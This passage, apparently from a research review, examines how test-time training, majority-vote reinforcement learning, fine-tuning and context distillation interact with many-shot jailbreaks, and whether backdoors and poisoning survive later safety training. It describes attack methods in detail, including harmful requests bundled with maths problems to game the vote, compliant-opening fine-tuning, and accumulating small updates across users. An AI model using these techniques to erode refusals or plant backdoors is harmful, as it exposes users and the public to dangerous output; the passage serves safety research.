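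Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training reinforces whichever behaviour is already dominant. The table supports this for models that mostly refused, but less clearly for models that mostly complied. Of the three models that started above 50%, Qwen 2.5 1.5B became more harmful, Llama 3 8B hardly changed from an already high rate, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B fell from 74% to 0%.

The researchers attribute the imbalance to how the program extracts labels. When an answer contains no number, its last token becomes the label. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 47 of 64 answers are harmful and 17 are refusals, refusals win the vote when they all end in the same token and no more than five harmful answers share a last token.

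That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Khattar and colleagues also tested giving every answer without a number the same empty label. Refusals and harmful answers should then have earned the same reward, yet refusals grew even stronger in some cases. Perhaps harmful answers contain numbers more often, such as in lists of steps, and so lose the vote. The pattern did not hold across all the models and jailbreaks, and they leave the question open.

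### Safer or just broken?

Some of these low rates may come from models breaking down rather than from stronger refusals. Khattar and colleagues found that harmful prompts reduced the benefit of training on maths for every model, an effect they call a reasoning tax. In the training logs, they saw models repeating stock phrases. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, often answered 0 whatever the problem.

The loss in maths performance differs between the two families. Llama 3.2 1B solved 6.2% of the maths problems before training and 10.8% after training on maths alone. It solved 1.2% when the training also included harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama 3 8B fell from 6.5% to 0% when the researchers added the jailbreaks optimised for it. Both models had become worse at everything the researchers measured, so it would be a mistake to call them safer.

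The Qwen models are better evidence. After training with harmful prompts, Qwen 2.5 0.5B solved more of the maths problems (10.7% to 13.3%, up from 8%), while its attack success rate fell to between 0% and 5%. Training on maths alone lowered attack success by only 3 to 6 percentage points, which suggests the harmful prompts caused most of the fall. For Llama 3.2 3B on WildJailbreak, however, maths alone cut the rate from 35% to 5%, a larger drop than when the harmful prompts were included.

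There are other reasons for caution. The starting rates vary between experiments. Llama 3.2 1B began at 20% on WildJailbreak in one and 6% in another, so a change of a few points means little. The researchers also did not measure whether the models refused harmless requests more often, a likely side effect of rewarding refusals. All five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### When reinforcement learning increases harm

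Replacing the harmful prompts with harmless ones had the opposite effect. When Khattar and colleagues mixed 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts into the maths problems, attack success on JailbreakV-28k rose for every model. It rose from 27% to 38% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, from 9% to 22% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 4% to 20% for Llama 3.2 3B, and by 2 or 3 points for the other two models. The researchers think that rewarding models for following instructions made them more willing to follow harmful ones too.

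With this update rule, screening out any text that works as an attack prompt would remove the prompts that strengthened refusals and leave the ones that weakened them.

An attacker can also exploit the vote. Khattar and colleagues combined a harmful request and a maths problem in one prompt and told the model to answer both, so the vote depends on the maths answer. A reply that refuses the whole prompt contains no number and earns no reward. A reply that answers both parts can earn the reward for the maths, and the gradient step then makes the entire reply more probable, including the harmful part.

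With these combined prompts, the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%, and the model's maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. Both Qwen models also became more harmful. But when the researchers built Llama's combined prompts from JailbreakV-28k instead of the optimised collection, harm rose only modestly for the first 100 steps and then returned to its original level. Since the model that reached 45% was also failing at maths, the judge might have mistaken some incoherent replies for harmful ones.

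The researchers tried giving a reward only when the winning answer was a number. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, this stopped ordinary harmful prompts from affecting safety or maths, but it didn't stop the combined prompts, which produce a number.

Antonelli and colleagues tested a supervised version of the same idea, training each model on a compliant opening to the request it was about to answer. The average ASR@10 with LoRA reached 93%. Qwen 3 32B, which barely changed when it trained on the request alone, reached 96% after five steps. The test assumes that the attacker can choose the reply the model trains on. A majority vote normally prevents that, so the combined prompts have to disguise the harmful answer as part of a maths solution.

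Nobody has published a test of this method on many-shot prompts. If it behaved as it did on ordinary jailbreaks, the many-shot success rate could help predict the direction of the change. A prompt with too few examples to make the model comply most of the time would strengthen its refusals, while a longer one might make compliance win the vote. But the average success rate would not be enough, because the method votes on each request separately. A 30% average could mean that the model almost always complies with a few requests and never with the rest, in which case training would make it more harmful on those few and safer on the others.

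### Comparing the update rules

| Update rule | Text that the loss covers | Does the model train on replies? | Effect it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | The attacker's requests and compliant openings | Yes, the attacker's | Amplify | Measured against reading the same examples |
| Fine-tuning on a compliant opening to the request | The opening only | Yes, the attacker's | Amplify | Measured against no training |
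| Fine-tuning on the bare request | The request | No | Amplify a little on some small models | Measured against no training |
| Next-token steps while reading (Tandon and colleagues) | The whole prompt, then the model's own output | Yes, both | Unclear: the pattern may carry over, but copying from distant examples should weaken | Inferred from loss and recall |
| Layer-by-layer updates with next-token targets (Feng and colleagues) | The whole prompt, through targets inside each layer | Yes, the attacker's | Probably amplify | Inferred from the update formula |
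| Reconstruction layers, including Titans | Internal representations of each token | Yes, indirectly | Possibly weaken | Inferred from the target and recall |
| Training on selected passages | Whatever the model considers relevant | Depends on the selection | Unclear | None |
| Reinforcement learning by majority vote | The model's answers, weighted by reward | Yes, the model's own | Mostly weaken, but amplify if harmful answers win or accompany a correct-looking number | Measured against the model before training |

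As the last column shows, only the experiments with harmful examples compared training on a text with reading the same text. Khattar and colleagues compared models before and after training, so their results show that reinforcement learning can make a model safer than it was before. They don't show that it weakens a many-shot prompt that is still in the model's context.

### Do any deployed models work this way?

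As of December 2026, no company seems to have announced a widely used model that takes gradient steps on a user's prompt before answering it. A provider could do this without saying so, and has commercial reasons to try, since the model of Tandon and colleagues processes long prompts much faster than full attention. But their model took 3.4 times as long to train on short contexts, which they describe as a significant limitation.

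Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" framework that two Google researchers presented in October 2026. The model collects information in fast-changing memory while people use it. It then goes offline, moves that information into its long-term weights and trains on examples it generates itself. The article treats deployment as a future possibility.

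Companies retrain models on data collected while the models are in use. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their work applications, collect data on how well it performs and retrain it automatically. Harvey, a client, uses the platform to teach models to analyse contracts. Trajectory's founders stress that people keep control of the training.

This is closer to repeated fine-tuning than to test-time training, because the model learns from accumulated use rather than from the prompt it is about to answer. A harmful dialogue would enter the training data alongside many ordinary ones, so the experiments that mixed a few harmful examples into thousands of harmless ones are a better guide to the risk than the experiments on single prompts.

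## Does the effect last after the harmful text is gone?

When a service retrains a model on what its users type, deleting a conversation doesn't delete what the model learned from it. A many-shot attack, by contrast, works only while the model can attend to the harmful dialogues, so it stops when the user starts a new conversation or later text pushes the dialogues out of the context window. The model's own compliant replies may stay in the window a little longer, however, and could act as further shots.

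The effect of a gradient step lasts until the provider resets the weights or later training reverses the change.

### What a reset does

Antonelli and colleagues restored the original weights after every response. With this reset, a harmful change to the model lasts for only one exchange and doesn't affect the next user. But the attacker already has the harmful answer before the reset, and can upload the same examples again with the next request.

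The effect outlasts the text, at least within a session. Feng and colleagues simulated a chat service that keeps its LoRA weights until the session ends. With those weights, Qwen 3 8B remained more compliant than the original model even without the earlier conversation. If such a service let users clear the chat but kept the LoRA weights, a conversation that looked new would start with the more compliant model.

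If the updates change the original weights and not just a LoRA adapter, the provider has to keep a clean copy of the weights and reload it. Neither study measured how long the harm lasts over many exchanges without a reset.

### Adding up small updates

Updates that each do little harm might also add up if a provider keeps them. Llama 3 70B is the best model for examining this because a single step barely affected it. The table gives Antonelli and colleagues' results on two sets of harmful requests after LoRA training on five compliant openings.

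| Steps | AdvBench, attack success | AdvBench, ASR@10 | JailbreakBench, attack success | JailbreakBench, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4% | 1.1% | 4% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 10% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 28% | 4.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 94% | 54.1% | 85% |
| 10 | 52.0% | 86% | 48.3% | 84% |

Suppose five users each upload five such examples, and the service takes one training step per user. If it resets the weights after each user, each gets a model with an ASR@10 of 10% on AdvBench. Even if all five made the same request and their results were independent, at least one would get a harmful reply for at most 41% of requests ($1 - 0.9^5$).

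If the service kept the updates, ASR@10 would be 28% after the second user's step and 94% after the fifth. A sixth person who uploaded nothing and asked a harmful question would be using the same compromised model. Testing each update alone might not reveal the problem, because one step raised the number of harmful replies only from 9 to 20 out of 500.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and the calculation depends on three assumptions.

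One is that the updates push the weights in a similar direction. Feng and colleagues give an approximation that shows why this matters. If $y$ is a harmful reply, then after a series of small updates

$$\log p_{\text{after}}(y) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y) \approx \sum_t \Delta_t \cdot g$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change in the weights from update $t$, and $g$ is the direction that would raise the probability of the reply $y$ fastest. An update raises that probability if it points partly along $g$, lowers it if it points against $g$, and has no effect on it if it is at right angles to $g$.

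Updates on different subjects may have little combined effect. In the chat experiment, Feng and colleagues replaced the training text with harmful questions on another subject, harmless questions on the same subject, or ordinary instructions. With each replacement, ASR@10 stayed within 11 percentage points of the rate without training, whereas the original questions had raised it by 16 to 31 points. Five users who asked about five different crimes might therefore do little damage together.

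However, that training text contained only questions. When Antonelli and colleagues trained smaller models on compliant openings from one category of harm, the models also complied with requests in other categories, so updates on compliant replies probably push the weights in a shared direction. The 70B runs still favoured accumulation, because every step in a run used the same five examples.

The calculation also assumes that every step uses the same learning rate, which is doubtful because Antonelli and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each number of steps. The 70B model's one-step result may come from a lower learning rate than the others, and five steps at that rate might not reach 94%.

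A smaller learning rate would delay the damage but might not prevent it. At a learning rate of 0.1, one compliant example raises the toy model's compliance by only half a percentage point, which a provider would hardly notice. After about 40 such examples, each from a different user, the model complies half the time.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the model does no other training between the harmful updates. In the toy model, a training step on a refusal pushes the weight back, and the push gets stronger as the model becomes more compliant. If training continues on a mixture of compliant replies and refusals, the model's compliance rate settles near the share of compliant replies in the mixture, which is about 5% with 20 refusals for every compliant reply and 50% with equal numbers. Messages about recipes or spreadsheets don't affect this weight, so training on any number of them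 would leave the harm in place.

Real refusals may have more effect than harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on equal numbers of each, it complied 23% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if both had equal effect.

### Later training on clean text

Training a real model on harmless text, such as text about recipes and spreadsheets, changes the weights that matter for safety. Researchers have measured whether enough of this training removes the effects of an earlier attack, mostly in studies of backdoors.

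Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its original training on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly. In one run, they inserted five batches of poisoned text near the end of a 143,000-batch training schedule. Attack success then fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each equal reduction took several times as much clean text as the one before.

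How fast the backdoor faded also depended on how the poison entered the training data, but the ranking of the methods was not consistent. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues had only three such comparisons and decline to generalize from them.

Clean training also made the backdoor harder to notice. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. It soon stopped making these mistakes but still switched to German on the real trigger.

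Fine-tuning removed a backdoor more completely. Souly and colleagues planted one in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model on 100,000 harmless examples. Attack success fell to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They list this training as 32,000 steps in a caption, but the batch size of 32 in their methods implies about 3,100.

Whether an attack survives safety training seems to depend on what the attack teaches. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and harmless and followed this with preference training. Three of their four attacks survived:

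- a trigger that makes the model write gibberish, which worked on up to 100% of prompts after safety training and still worked when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned
- a trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions
- a bias towards certain products or false facts, which needs no trigger and so affects every user

Only the jailbreak attack, in which a trigger should have made the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training. A likely reason is that safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests and none that deal with gibberish or printer brands. But the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when given the jailbreak trigger, so safety training had not completely removed the attack's effect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent jailbreak,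 in which case a more capable model might retain one.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports the idea that later safety training can disable a jailbreak. It reports that poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for over 90% attack success when the trigger was present. In a test with a lower poisoning rate, preference training on clean data made replies with and without the trigger score about the same at three model sizes.

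However, Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Claude model to have two kinds of backdoor, and that both survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

All the triggered attacks leave the model's ordinary refusals in place, unlike test-time training on harmful dialogues. If a model has stopped refusing in general, harmless text doesn't teach it to refuse again and may weaken its refusals further. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on three ordinary tasks and on 100 harmful examples, then tried to repair them with one safety example. The table gives attack success before fine-tuning, after it, and after the repair.

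| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database queries | 1.5% → 18.5% → 0% | 23.6% → 34.5% → 17.0% | 12.1% → 27.0% → 9.7% |
| School maths | 1.5% → 7.6% → 0% | 23.6% → 29.4% → 16.4% | 12.1% → 14.5% → 9.1% |
| Summarising chats | 1.5% → 30.9% → 0% | 23.6% → 45.2% → 18.5% | 12.1% → 33.9% → 10.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% → 95.5% → 0% | 23.6% → 98.5% → 16.4% | 12.1% → 98.8% → 10.0% |

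Every ordinary task raised attack success on every model, so a provider that kept its test-time updates couldn't count on updates from harmless users to undo those from harmful ones.

### Repairing refusals on purpose

The last figure in each cell of the table is much more encouraging. The repair was ten passes over a single example, a request about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal, which an algorithm had picked from 256 candidates. All three models ended up less likely to comply than before the harmful training, and their scores on the ordinary tasks hardly changed. On Llama 2, the repair took one or two minutes of computing time.

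Zhang, He and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of safety examples, which lie mostly along a few directions nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. One safety example can therefore cover most of what the model needs to relearn.

The toy model suggests another reason. After 32 steps on compliant replies at a learning rate of 1, it complies 96% of the time. Four steps on a refusal bring this down to 49%, and ten bring it down to 14%. The harmful steps moved the weight less and less as the model became more compliant, whereas the first refusal steps are large. Doubling the harmful steps to 64 adds only one to the number of refusal steps needed to bring compliance below 50%. This fits the report by Zhang, He and colleagues that the repair worked however many harmful examples they used.

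Other studies needed more data, though still not much. Souly and colleagues took two versions of GPT-3.5 that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut attack success to below 30% but did not remove the backdoor entirely. Switching to German was a stand-in for harmful behaviour, and they say they did not test realistic safety training.

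Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred benign examples restored good behaviour in emergently misaligned models. Updates on ordinary users' text might therefore make a model less likely to give malicious advice, even while they weaken its refusals.

These results make accumulated harm look fixable if someone checks for it. A provider could take a few refusal steps at regular intervals, or whenever a test on harmful requests shows a rise. But this is not enough on its own. Zhang, He and colleagues mainly measured ability with task scores and general knowledge, which would not reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless requests. A repair also does nothing for people who have already received harmful answers.

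### Copying a prompt into the weights

Training on harmful dialogues changes a model in a different way from reading them, but there is also a procedure for making a prompt's own effect permanent. In context distillation, a model with the prompt in its context acts as the teacher, and a copy without the prompt, the student, trains to match it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes the method. If $C$ is the prompt and $X$ the text that follows, the student minimises

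$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the student, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their probabilities are. It is zero when they agree completely.

Distillation teaches the model to respond as though the prompt were there, while ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt teaches it to write more text like the prompt. The toy model complies 11.4% of the time with the shots in its context. Distilling the shots moves its weight until the student complies equally often without them, and then the gradient is zero. Fine-tuning on a compliant reply keeps increasing compliance beyond that rate.

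The difference between distilling a harmful prompt and fine-tuning on its text could matter a great deal. Most of the models tested by Antonelli and colleagues resisted five-example prompts, so distilling those prompts should leave these models about as safe as before, although fine-tuning on the same text made them unsafe. But if a student model retained the whole effect of the 256-shot attack by Chen and colleagues on Qwen 2.5 7B, it would comply with harmful requests about 39.5% of the time, even without the attack in its context. For this kind of update, the many-shot success rate would directly estimate the lasting harm.

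On harmless tasks, students retain most of what the prompt provides. *Efficient LLM Context Distillation* (2024) reports that students distilled from teachers with 16 examples in context were about as accurate as the teachers, including on data from a different source. But the students also trained on 32 further inputs, which may account for some of their accuracy. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes transferring to students the behaviour set by system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for medical questions and safety classification.

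*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) treats the teacher's performance with the prompt as an upper limit on what distillation can achieve, but this need not hold when the teacher is a larger model. *On-Policy Context Distillation* found that small students benefited from a large teacher's knowledge through distillation, but did worse when the same knowledge was put in their prompts. A prompt that fails on a small model could therefore still affect it through distillation from a larger teacher.

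The distilled effect also differs from the effect of the original prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the prompt back often made a distilled student worse, even on problems it already solved without the prompt. In the toy model, the two effects would add up and raise compliance to 25%. Real models evidently don't just add them, so we can't assume that pasting the harmful dialogues into a distilled model's prompt would strengthen the attack.

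No published experiment seems to have distilled a many-shot jailbreak into a model's weights. Providers have a reason to distill long prompts, since it saves space in the context window and reduces the computation needed to process the same prompt repeatedly. A provider that distilled each user's long history might distill a jailbreak by accident, because it would treat 200 harmful dialogues like any other history.
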